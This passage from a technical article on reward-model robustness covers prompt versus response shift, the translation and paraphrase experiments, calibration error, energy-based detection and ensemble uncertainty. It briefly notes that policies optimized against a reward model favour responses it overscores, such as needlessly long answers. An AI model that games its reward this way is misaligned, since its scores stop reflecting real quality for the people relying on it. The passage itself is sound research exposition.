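| Llama, whole solution | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

With the question deleted, the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model still produced about 80% of the improvement it had produced with the question, and the Llama model that scores whole solutions produced about 70%. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is coherent, and much less on whether it solves the problem.

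The results with the wrong question complicate that conclusion. Deleting the question was harmless, but replacing it made the Llama models' selections slightly worse than using no reward model. These models evidently use the question when there is one. A written solution often repeats the numbers and conditions of the problem, so a reward model may be able to reconstruct much of the question from it. In that case, good performance without the question is weak evidence about how the model uses a question that is present.

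Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in questions with random ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this changed the scores more than deleting the question did. They treat this as further evidence that the models reward consistency. But a correct solution to the original problem is usually wrong once the numbers change, so a good reward model should score it differently.

The study is only indirect evidence about pairwise training. Xu and colleagues mainly studied reward models trained to predict whether individual solutions are correct, and the loss they describe for these models does not cancel c(x). The models could still rank solutions fairly well without the question, so pairwise training isn't necessary for this behaviour.

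### When ignoring the prompt is a defect

A reward model that relies on s(y) will look robust in a test that changes the prompts but leaves the better-written response as the right choice. It will fail when the better response depends on the prompt. Suppose one response explains how to return a damaged item and another, slightly better written, explains how to cancel an order. The first is right for a customer who wants to return an item, and the second for a customer who wants to cancel. A reward model that ignores the prompt chooses the same response for both customers, so it is right half the time, however well it judges writing.

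Most preference pairs contain two responses to the same prompt that are both at least roughly on topic, so pairs in which relevance decides which response is better may be rare in tests. Suppose they make up 5% of the pairs, and a reward model that ignores the prompt is right on 50% of them and 80% of the others. Its accuracy is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50%, or 78.5%, which makes it look robust. If new users ask more specific questions and this prompt shift raises the share of such pairs to 30%, accuracy falls to 71%.

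The drops under related prompts suggest that current reward models would handle the customer-service example better than this. But a model that lowers one response's score under a related prompt may still choose wrongly between two responses that both look relevant. For example, two answers to a legal question may both be on topic when only one applies to the user's country. The difference between m(x, y₁) and m(x, y₂) may then be small compared with a difference in style.

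### When scores from different prompts are compared

The cancellation also fails when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by filtering a training dataset to keep the highest-scoring responses, whichever prompts they answer. If c(x) is two points too high for cooking questions, the filtered dataset will contain too many answers to cooking questions, even if the reward model ranks the answers to each question perfectly.

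*Poolwise* is mainly about this use. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with four rated responses per prompt, and kept the top-scoring 30% of all the responses. With the six reward models in the table above, the selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for random selection.

They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This could not change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points for the models trained on pairs and 0.07 to 0.15 points for those trained on ratings.

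The differences between prompts therefore contained useful information, even in models whose training loss did not constrain c(x). This may be partly because a prompt's average score also includes s(y) and m(x, y) for the responses it usually gets. Some prompts get better answers than others, and subtracting the average removes that information.

On other data, score differences between prompts can be misleading. In HelpSteer2, the average human rating hardly varied from prompt to prompt, but differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. A fixed score threshold is risky for the same reason. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. The two datasets also contain responses from different sources, so the new prompts may not be the only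 cause.

Accuracy won't reveal this problem, since it is measured only by comparing responses to the same prompt. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models to match either the full ratings or only the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained only on differences were slightly more accurate (76.1% versus 75.3%), but the responses they selected across prompts were 0.118 points less helpful.

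A developer who wants to filter data or set a threshold can train on ratings, as in that experiment. Training on preferences between responses to different prompts would also help, because c(x) no longer cancels when the prompts differ. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* found such preferences useful for other reasons.

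## An experiment that changed prompts and responses separately

If how reward models rank pairs depends mostly on the response term, changing the responses should reduce the models' accuracy more than changing the prompts. LeVine and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 by translating the prompts, the responses or both into another language. This appears to be the first experiment to separate the two changes. Clymer and colleagues studied reward models under shift at about the same time, but changed prompts and responses together.

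### How the test worked

The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, tested an existing reward model and trained nothing. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, had made the reward model from DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with under 500 million parameters. The test pairs came from Summarize From Feedback, the dataset that OpenAI collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Each prompt is a text, such as a request for relationship advice, and the two responses are summaries of it. OpenAssistant had trained the reward model on the same dataset, so the original English texts are in-distribution.

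LeVine and colleagues translated the prompts and responses into French, German and Spanish with OPUS-MT, a set of open machine-translation models. For each language, they measured accuracy with only the prompts translated, only the responses translated, and both translated. Translating the responses meant translating both summaries in each pair. They kept the labels that people had given the English summaries.

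Every condition therefore used the same underlying texts and labels. Differences in annotation guidelines or test set difficulty can't explain the results, although they might explain the results of the transfers between datasets that Le and colleagues studied.

### Accuracy after translation

The reward model was 72.3% accurate when everything was in English, so it had 22.3 points of above-chance accuracy to lose.

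| Language | Only prompts translated | Only responses translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 70.30% | 65.52% | 64.46% |
| German | 70.18% | 65.17% | 63.54% |
| Spanish | 70.38% | 66.39% | 65.32% |
| **Average** | **70.29%** | **65.69%** | **64.44%** |
| Loss from 72.3% | 2.0 points | 6.6 points | 7.9 points |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 9% | 30% | 35% |

In all three languages, translating the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. This matches the cancellation argument's prediction, although the experiment did not test the argument itself.

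Translating only the prompts and translating only the responses lowered accuracy by a combined 8.6 points, close to the 7.9 points lost when both were translated. Accuracy was 1.25 points lower with both translated than with only the responses translated. This helps to rule out the explanation that translated responses reduced accuracy because a French summary looks wrong underneath an English text. If that mismatch were the problem, translating the prompt as well would have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

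LeVine and colleagues report the three averages with ranges of ±0.08, ±0.52 and ±0.73 points, which are standard deviations across French, German and Spanish. These ranges show that the three languages gave similar results, but not how much the results would vary between reward models trained separately on the same data, because there was only one reward model.

The paper also does not report the number of test pairs. An accuracy near 70% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points with 1,000 pairs and about 0.5 points with 10,000. The differences between conditions are more precise because each condition uses the same pairs. But the three languages also share those pairs, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests. The loss of 6.6 points is probably too large to be sampling error, but the loss of 2.0 points may not be.

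A small loss of accuracy also doesn't prove that the reward model mostly ignored the translated prompts, because changes in its verdicts can offset each other. A loss of 2.0 points could mean that 2% of verdicts went from right to wrong and none went the other way, or that 10% went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts changed.

### What a French-speaking user would change

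Translating only the prompts isolates their effect on the reward model's judgement, but this condition rarely occurs in practice, because people who submit a French text usually get a French summary. If the generator has always answered French texts in French, the arrival of French-speaking users is pure prompt shift by the definition used here, yet the reward model now receives both prompts and responses in French. The relevant loss is then the 7.9 points measured with both translated, rather than the 2.0 points measured with only the prompts translated.

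A developer planning to launch a product in France should therefore expect a larger loss than the one in the first column, because the experiment suggests that most of the loss would come from the French responses. To reduce it, the developer would need labels on French responses, even though the change began with the users.

### Randomly editing words

A text is either translated or not, so translation cannot show how accuracy changes as a shift grows. To measure this, LeVine and colleagues edited words at random and gradually raised the rate of edits. At a rate of 25%, a question about whether a relationship could be fixed became one about whether "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid". They repeated the test ten times with different random edits.

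Accuracy fell as the editing rate rose, and edits to responses reduced it more than edits to prompts. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers had expected. They show this result in a graph but give no exact figure.

A reward model cannot check a summary against a meaningless text, so with random prompts its scores must depend mainly on the summaries. But like the solutions to mathematics problems, the summaries may reveal much of the missing prompt. Two summaries of the same text usually mention the same people and events, which indicate roughly what the text was about.

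The results for heavily edited responses are harder to interpret. If both summaries are strings of random words, neither is better, and any reward model's accuracy should approach 50%, so a fall to that level would not show whether the reward model is robust. The comparison is fairer at low editing rates, where the summaries still make sense. LeVine and colleagues found that translation had about the same effects as editing with a probability of 15%, which is near the low end.

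*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later survey, confuses the two tests when it reports the fall to 65.69%. That fall came from translating the responses, but the survey attributes it to replacing words in the responses with random ones. It correctly attributes the 70.29% to translating the prompts. The same translation models produced both figures, but a reader of the survey would think that they came from different kinds of change and could not be compared.

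Liu and colleagues also cite the result in a passage about responses from different language models, such as the shorter solutions from Llama models and the longer ones from Qwen models. Neither translation nor random editing reproduces the effect of switching models, since a new model may write in the same language as the old one but differ in length, structure and quality.

### Could translation have changed the right answers?

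The labels record which English summary people preferred, and LeVine and colleagues did not collect new labels for the translations. Translation may have changed which summary is better. If people preferred a summary because it read more smoothly, a clumsy translation of both summaries could remove or reverse that advantage. An advantage from including the main point of the text would probably survive.

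Outdated labels are mainly a problem when the responses are translated. When only the prompt is translated, the reward model compares the same two summaries that people compared, and a reasonable translation of the source text should not change which is better. Outdated labels would therefore exaggerate the loss from response shift more than the loss from prompt shift.

We can calculate how many labels would have to be wrong to explain the whole result. Assume that the reward model judges French summaries as well as English ones, so it agrees with the right answer on 72.3% of pairs. Assume also that translation reverses the right answer for a fraction f of the pairs, regardless of whether the reward model judges them correctly. On the reversed pairs, the reward model agrees with the old label only when it is wrong, which is 27.7% of the time. Its measured accuracy is then

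0.723 × (1 − f) + 0.277 × f = 0.723 − 0.446f

For measured accuracy to fall by 6.6 points, f must be 0.066/0.446, so translation would have to reverse the right answer for about 15% of pairs. If translation instead made the two summaries equally good, the old label would be no better than chance for those pairs. Each pair would then lower measured accuracy by half as much, so about 30% of pairs would have to be affected.

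The 15% estimate assumes that reversals are unrelated to the reward model's errors, and it could be too high or too low if they are related. If translation reversed only pairs that the reward model judges correctly, reversing 6.6% of all pairs would be enough to explain the drop in accuracy. But translation is most likely to reverse close pairs, on which reward models also tend to do worse. If the reward model were right on only 60% of the affected pairs, reversing 1% of all pairs would lower accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a third of all pairs would have to be reversed. The 15% estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

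Fewer wrong labels would be needed to overturn the comparison between prompts and responses. Under the original assumption about errors, if about 11% of pairs were reversed, the reward model's real accuracy on translated responses would be 70.3%, the same as on translated prompts. If 5% were reversed, its real accuracy would be 67.4%, a loss of 4.9 points, which is still more than twice the loss from translating prompts.

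Outdated labels could explain a good part of the 6.6-point drop, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it. Asking French speakers to label a few hundred translated pairs would show how much they explain. An easier check would be to translate the summaries into French and back into English. If accuracy fell by nearly as much as before, the drop would come from the rewriting, and the reward model's knowledge of French would matter little.

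### One small model and one task

The choice of summarization as the task probably reduces the effect of prompt shift, because a mistranslated phrase matters less in a long text than in a short summary of it. The summaries also repeat the prompt's main content. An answer to a legal or medical question may not repeat the question, so a reward model that misread the question would have less chance of recovering its meaning from the answer.

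The result may also depend on which languages the reward model handles well. LeVine and colleagues conjecture that translation did no more damage than light editing because pre-training on text in many languages led the underlying model to represent French and English texts with the same meaning in similar ways. If they are right, translation would do more damage to a reward model that is weaker in French, and might do very little to one that is excellent in it. Neither result would be much evidence of how the model would handle a new style of English.

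LeVine and colleagues describe translation as a natural but coarse shift. They left for future work the questions of whether other reward models behave the same way and whether changes of style or subject have similar effects. Their paper also covers calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, where changing the responses again had larger effects than changing the prompts.

### Later experiments

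No one appears to have published a replication of the full experiment, with all four combinations of prompts and responses, on a reward model from 2025 or 2026. Later studies have tested parts of it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired responses with random, similar and reworded prompts, but in those tests they measured changes in scores, not accuracy, and did not make matching changes to the responses.

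The closest experiment to a replication, by Razin and colleagues, changed only the responses. They trained reward models from six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, using 2,000 English pairs from UltraFeedback. They then used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the responses in 200 test pairs or translate them into French or Spanish.

| Test responses | Average accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
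|---|---|---|
| Original English | 75.2% | |
| English paraphrases | 68.7% | 26% |
| Spanish translations | 66.2% | 36% |
| French translations | 64.5% | 42% |

LeVine and colleagues' reward model lost 27% of its above-chance accuracy on Spanish responses and 30% on French ones. The newer and mostly much larger models lost more, even with translations from GPT-4.1, a far more capable system than OPUS-MT. An old reward model and rough translations therefore probably don't fully explain the earlier result. But the newer reward models were trained on only 2,000 pairs, and more data might have made them more robust. With 200 test pairs, each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

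Performance can drop without a change of language. Paraphrasing alone lowered it by 6.5 points. GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to keep the meaning and reuse as few of the original words as possible.

Razin and colleagues also read 40 of the paraphrases to check whether they kept the original meaning, and found one that did not. GPT-5 mini compared all 400 with the originals and marked nine as possibly invalid. If those nine belonged to nine different pairs and reversed the right answer in each, 4.5% of the labels would be wrong. By the calculation above, about 13% would have to be wrong to explain the whole loss. The check makes wrong labels a less likely explanation, though a paraphrase can keep the meaning of a response and still make it less clear or less pleasant to read. The researchers did not report a similar check of the translations.

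Every prompt stayed in English, so this experiment can't show whether translating the prompts would have done less harm. A smaller experiment in the same paper varied both the prompts and the responses. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over responses that disagreed. They then tested the models on new statements, on reworded responses, and on both together.

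Ordinary reward models made no mistakes in any of these tests. The researchers also tested implicit reward models, which calculate a response's score from the probability that a language model gives it. These were perfect on new statements with the original responses, but only about 2% accurate on reworded responses, whether the statements were old or new. The new statements were of the same kind as the old ones, so the experiment barely tested prompt shift. It does show that the same change in responses can leave one type of reward model fully accurate and make another type, trained on the same pairs, almost always wrong.

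## Confidence and calibration under each shift

A drop in accuracy does less harm if confidence drops with it, because a developer can then send the low-confidence pairs to a person or a stronger model. In the translation experiment, LeVine and colleagues also measured how well the reward model's confidence matched its accuracy. Translating the responses made the match worse, while translating the prompts made it better.

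### Confidence and expected calibration error

A reward model's confidence in a pair is the probability it gives to the response with the higher score. The softmax function turns the two scores, r₁ and r₂, into probabilities that add up to 1, and the confidence is the larger of them:

confidence = max(e^r₁, e^r₂) / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Confidence equals σ(|r₁ − r₂|), so it depends only on the size of the margin and never falls below 0.5. The part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction, as it does in the ranking.

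A reward model is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 0.8, on 60% of those where it is 0.6, and so on. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it departs from this. The tester groups pairs by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (group's share of all pairs) × |average confidence − accuracy|

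Suppose a reward model has a confidence of 0.8 on 60 pairs and gets 65% of them right, and a confidence of 0.6 on another 40 and gets 55% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in both groups. If it had been right on 65% of the second group, it would have been underconfident there, but the ECE would still be 0.11.

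*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibration" in a different sense. It defines a response's calibrated reward as the share of a reference generator's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. A response that outscores 85 out of 100 has a calibrated reward of 0.85. This rank doesn't measure how likely the reward model is to be right. A reward model that always preferred the worse response would still produce a full range of ranks from 0 to 1.

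### Calibration after translation

The table gives the averages over French, German and Spanish. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the average confidence if the reward model was overconfident in every group.

| Translated text | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.53% | 86.8% |
| Prompts | 70.29% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| Responses | 65.69% | 20.03% | 85.7% |
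| Both | 64.44% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

The ECE fell by 3.7 points with translated prompts and rose by 5.5 points with translated responses. The fall was two-thirds the size of the rise, although LeVine and colleagues call it "very slight" and conclude that new prompts hardly affect calibration. Results were similar across the three languages, with an ECE between 10.6% and 11.1% for translated prompts and between 19.2% and 20.5% for translated responses.

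The last column suggests why the two changes had opposite effects. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but average confidence by only about 1. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and confidence by nearly 6. Confidence had been too high, so this drop brought it closer to accuracy.

Translated prompts would probably not have improved the calibration of a reward model that was already well calibrated on English. If the model's confidence had started 14.5 points lower and changed by the same amounts, it would have been about 3.7 points underconfident with translated prompts and 5.5 points overconfident with translated responses. Both shifts would then have made calibration worse, though underconfidence is the safer error.

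These estimates depend on the assumption that the reward model was overconfident in every group. If it was underconfident in some groups, its average confidence was lower than the table suggests. The prompt-only term can't explain any fall in confidence, since it cancels when one summary's score is subtracted from the other's. The French texts must have reduced the differences between the two English summaries' scores, perhaps because the reward model could no longer check details against the source.

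Outdated labels also make the reward model look more overconfident than it is. If translation changed which response is better independently of the model's errors, it would have to do so in about 13% of pairs to explain the whole 5.5-point rise in ECE.

### Why heavily edited responses give a low error

When LeVine and colleagues randomly edited words instead of translating, edits to prompts barely changed calibration, even at high rates. Edits to responses made calibration worse at low rates, because accuracy fell faster than confidence and the reward model became overconfident. At high rates, confidence fell quickly too, and the ECE ended up lower than for the original texts.

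The reward model can have a low ECE at that point without having recovered its accuracy. If its average confidence on pairs of random words is 0.52 and its accuracy is 50%, its ECE could be only 0.02, and guessing at random with a confidence of 0.5 would give an ECE of zero.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) warns that measures based on groups can reward a predictor that gives the same probability for every input. The paper also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right choice, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and the coin scores 0.25. The reward model in the earlier example, which was right on 61% of pairs with an ECE of 0.11, also scores exactly 0.25, because its overconfidence cancels its gain from choosing better than chance. Lowering its two confidence levels to 0.65 and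 0.55 would improve the score to about 0.236 without changing any choices.

Low confidence on nonsense is still useful, because a developer can take it as a warning not to rely on the scores. Readable but slightly unfamiliar responses, such as the translated ones, are more dangerous because confidence stays high as accuracy falls.

### Detecting unfamiliar pairs

Since confidence can stay high on unfamiliar responses, LeVine and colleagues tried another warning signal, the energy score:

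energy = −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced the method for classifiers, such as models that sort images into categories. A classifier's score for a category tends to rise as an image looks more like that category's training examples, so low scores for every category, which produce high energy, suggest an unfamiliar image. A reward model's score is supposed to rise with quality instead. Two good summaries with scores of 2.0 and 1.2 have an energy of −2.37, while two poor ones with scores of −1 and −2 have an energy of 0.69. The poor pair therefore looks less familiar, even if the training data was full of such summaries.

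The detector separated translated from English pairs only moderately well. LeVine and colleagues report an AUROC of 63.11% with translated prompts, 72.84% with translated responses and 77.12% with both. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen translated pair has higher energy than a randomly chosen English one, and chance is 50%.

They also report false-positive rates at 95% detection of 71.5% for prompts, 71.46% for responses and 60.21% for both. If detection means catching translated pairs, a threshold that caught 95% of those with translated responses would also flag 71% of ordinary English pairs. Some researchers define the measure the other way round, in which case a threshold that accepted 95% of English pairs would also accept 71% of the translated ones. Either way, the detector is too weak to rely on for individual pairs. By this measure, translated responses were also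 no easier to detect than translated prompts, although LeVine and colleagues conclude that they were. (The paper's separate figure for French prompts, 60.88%, is probably a misprint for 68.88%, which would fit the reported average and standard deviation.)

Energy is also a weak signal in reward models because it includes the prompt-only term, c(x), which pairwise training leaves undetermined. If a prompt lowers both scores in the first example by 5, the energy rises from −2.37 to 2.63, while the margin and confidence stay the same. Two reward models could therefore have the same margin on every pair but different energies for the same prompts, so the prompts that look unfamiliar would depend on which model was used. Energy detected edited text better than confidence did, so c(x) may carry some information about familiarity, but the training loss doesn't ensure that it does.

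### Uncertainty estimates and the prompt-only term

The same term also distorts uncertainty estimates from ensembles, which are a common way to measure uncertainty. A developer trains several reward models, or several output layers on one language model, and treats disagreement among their scores as uncertainty. Suppose one member scores two responses 2.0 and 1.2, and another scores them −3.0 and −3.8. The standard deviation for each response is 3.5, which looks like serious disagreement, but both members score the first response 0.8 higher than the second.

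*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, deals with this by penalizing ensemble members whose scores for a pair do not add up to about zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) instead compared the margins from ten output layers trained on the same data. The margins differed as well as the scores, so the layers differed in more than c(x).

*RewardUQ* tested ensembles, Bayesian output layers and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to produce varied scores. The methods trained on UltraFeedback all had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench, a separate benchmark, at the two model sizes tested for calibration. *RewardUQ* only chose settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so calibration may have worsened somewhat on the new data. RewardBench changes both the prompts and the responses, so the test can't show which caused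 any decline.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) avoid c(x) by using a model that reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts the margin directly. They argue that uncertainty about a single response's score is not well defined when the training data contains only preferences. Their model also estimates how far the pair lies from its training data, 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference.

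Average uncertainty was higher on two unfamiliar benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on HelpSteer2-Preference. Within each benchmark, accuracy was lower on the more uncertain pairs. But higher average uncertainty on a dataset did not always mean lower accuracy. The model was 79.3% accurate on held-out HelpSteer2-Preference pairs, 68.0% on RM-Bench, and 87.3% on RewardBench, which was apparently easier despite being unfamiliar.

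The estimates were still useful for deciding which pairs needed a better judge. Sending the most uncertain 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model, raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. On RewardBench, with 42.5% of pairs sent, accuracy was 91.6% when pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 89.1% when they were chosen at random. These benchmarks also change prompts and responses together, so the results don't show whether the estimate is more sensitive to one change than the other.

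### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of new prompts. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the internal state of an OpenAssistant reward model as the reward model read ordinary responses. The network's errors tend to be larger on unusual responses, so they reduced each response's score by a penalty based on the network's error for that response.

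They trained the network on a Llama model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then used it for best-of-512 selection among the same model's responses to new GSM8K problems, the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and the various reasoning tasks in BigBench-Hard.

| Problem set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
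| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets, so this measure of unfamiliar responses seems to work on new prompts too. On the two new sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. However, new problems also bring different responses, and the experiment did not vary the generator on a fixed set of problems.

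Best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, so any part of the penalty that they all share doesn't affect which one is chosen. The gains must therefore come from differences between responses, some of which were differences in format. In one example, the response the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 gave a wrong answer and left out the required answer marker. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. The penalty may have worked partly by favouring the format that most GSM8K answers used.

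### Calibration for single responses

A reward model can also estimate the probability that a single response is correct. New prompts can harm the calibration of this estimate more than that of a comparison between two responses, where an error shared by every response to the prompt cancels out.

Policy training can use a reward model's predicted probability of success as the reward. *SWE-RM* (2025), which studies a reward model for software-engineering agents, shows that a calibrated reward gives the same average update as true labels of success or failure, and that calibration error biases the update.

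*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a company preprint on the company's own judge, tests the judge's calibration after several changes. The judge is built on a language model with about 27 billion parameters and estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. The researchers adjusted its probabilities with two parameters, fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions to mathematics problems. Four other language models had written the solutions. They then kept those two parameters fixed while they used the judge to train a small Qwen policy on mathematics problems.

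The judge remained fairly well calibrated on the policy's solutions, though slightly underconfident throughout training. Its ECE over 25,600 solutions was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that took its probabilities from the underlying language model's next-word predictions. Since the subject was still mathematics, the shift was mainly in the responses, which came from a new generator that then changed during training.

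New problems turned the judge's slight underconfidence into overconfidence. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed to solve. The judge's average probability was 0.28, although only 17% of the solutions were correct, and its ECE was 0.11. But the researchers had chosen these problems because the policy failed on them, and even a judge that was well calibrated across all problems would tend to look overconfident on that subset.

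A comparison across subjects avoids this kind of selection. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the parameters fitted on mathematics to answers from the same public collection in four other subjects, with 1,024 answers per subject. The table gives the ECE for both judges.

| Subject of the questions | Company's judge | Next-word judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (used for fitting) | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| General knowledge | 0.074 | 0.115 |
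| Following instructions | 0.075 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.088 | 0.110 |
| Programming | 0.142 | 0.233 |

If the same models wrote the answers in every subject, this is prompt shift, and it made both judges' calibration worse. However, the mathematics figures look better than they should, because the researchers measured them on the same data they used for fitting. Programming was hardest for the company's judge, which was right on only 74% of the programs to which it had originally given a probability above 0.9. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model can't detect every failure by reading code without running it.

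*WildReward* (2026) reports a much lower ECE, 2.76%, for preferences between pairs. But it fitted the two parameters on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half, so there was no shift. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts a range for each response's reward and guarantees how often the true value falls inside it, but only if the responses used for calibration and those scored later are interchangeable. That assumption fails once a policy's responses drift from the calibration data.

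For process reward models, which score unfinished solutions, the correct probability can depend on the generator. Park and colleagues define success as the chance that the language model will reach a correct answer from the steps written so far. If a strong model would succeed from some point 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, a score of 0.8 is right for the strong model and far too high for the weak one. The reward model is given the same text in both cases, with no information about which model will finish the solution. Park and colleagues found that two process reward models overestimated success more for weaker generators, and also more on unfamiliar competition problems than on MATH-500. The difference between generators is partly due to a change in the correct probability.

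Recalibration needs far fewer labels than training a reward model. With 100 labelled answers from the new subject, Agnihotri and Kapoor reduced their judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090 on programming and from 0.088 to 0.075 on graduate-level science. Adjusting the two parameters changes the probabilities but normally leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so it can correct overconfidence without making the judge better at choosing between responses.

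## Responses from another model or from an optimized policy

LeVine et al. and Razin et al. altered responses by translating, paraphrasing or garbling them. In practice, responses usually change because a developer switches to another language model or trains a policy to raise the reward model's scores. Both changes are response shift, but only the training favours responses that the reward model scores too high.

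### How selection concentrates overestimates

A model from another family writes differently, and a reward model may score its responses inaccurately. But nobody trained that model on this reward model's scores, so some of its responses will score too high and others too low. Choosing responses by score favors those that score too high.

Suppose a generator writes 16 equally good responses to a prompt, and each score is the true quality plus an error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Because the responses are equally good, the highest-scoring one is the one with the largest error, which averages about 1.77, compared with 0 for a response picked at random.

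Now suppose that quality varies as much as the errors do. The best-scoring of 16 responses scores about 2.50 above the average response. Half of that lead is real and half is error, so selecting this response improves quality by 1.25 over the average, and its score is 1.25 too high.

Selection also affects accuracy. If quality and error are normally distributed, accuracy on random pairs is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

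where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. Here ρ is 0.71 and accuracy is 75%. The other two figures in the table are approximate.

| Responses in the pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two random responses | 75% |
| Two winners, each the best-scoring of its own 16 | 66% |
| One winner and one random response | 85% |

The reward model is the same in all three rows. It overestimates winners by 1.25 on average, which cancels when it compares two of them. Accuracy still falls because winners' scores are close together and error accounts for more of the remaining difference. A winner and a random response are easier to rank because the winner is usually better. A test that compares an optimized policy's responses with ordinary ones may therefore make a reward model look more accurate than it is during training, when algorithms such as GRPO compare responses from the same policy.

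Reinforcement learning can do more damage than this example suggests, because repeated updates can make a once-rare type of response common, whereas best-of-16 selection can only pick from the responses the generator wrote. Real errors also follow patterns, so if a reward model scores long answers too high, a policy can learn to answer every prompt at length.

If a developer optimizes a policy against one reward model and scores the policy's responses with another, the optimization selects for the second model's errors only to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes.

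### Explicit and implicit reward models

Lin and colleagues tested reward models on responses from new generators, but they were mainly comparing two types of reward model. An explicit reward model outputs a score directly, as InstructGPT's did. An implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. Its score for a response depends on how much more probable that response is under the trained policy than under a reference model, usually the policy before DPO:

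r(x, y) = β log(π_DPO(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

β is a constant, which Lin and colleagues set to 0.03. Suppose training raises the logarithm of the preferred response's probability by 10 and lowers that of the other response by 30. The margin is then 0.03 × 40 = 1.2, which gives a preference probability of 0.77.

DPO applies the usual Bradley–Terry loss to this margin, so both types of reward model learn from the same pairs with the same loss. An implicit reward model can in theory represent any preferences that an explicit one can, but its score is a sum over the exact tokens of the response, which may explain why Razin and colleagues' implicit models handled rewording so poorly. Lin and colleagues also mention a conjecture that learning to generate preferred responses is harder than learning to recognize them.

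They trained both types on each of three preference datasets, starting from three language models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. They then tested each reward model on new pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows the results averaged over the three language models.

| Training dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Explicit, other datasets | Implicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets |
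|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6% | 66.8% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 67.9% | 78.8% | 65.4% |
| **Average** | **76.6%** | **66.3%** | **76.7%** | **63.5%** |

Implicit and explicit reward models were equally accurate on familiar data, but the explicit models were 2.8 points more accurate on the other datasets. Lin and colleagues report a mean drop of 3% and a maximum drop of 7% for implicit reward models. These figures measure how far the implicit models fell behind the explicit ones on unfamiliar data, not how much accuracy was lost to response shift.

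The loss from moving to unfamiliar data was much larger, at about 10 points for explicit models and 13 for implicit ones. But the datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labels, so those losses don't measure response shift either.

The explicit models did not do better in every comparison. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit version of the smallest model was about one point more accurate on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. It also scored 3.8 points higher on RewardBench. After training on HH-RLHF, however, the explicit version scored 6.9 points higher on RewardBench.

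### Testing a new generator and new prompts

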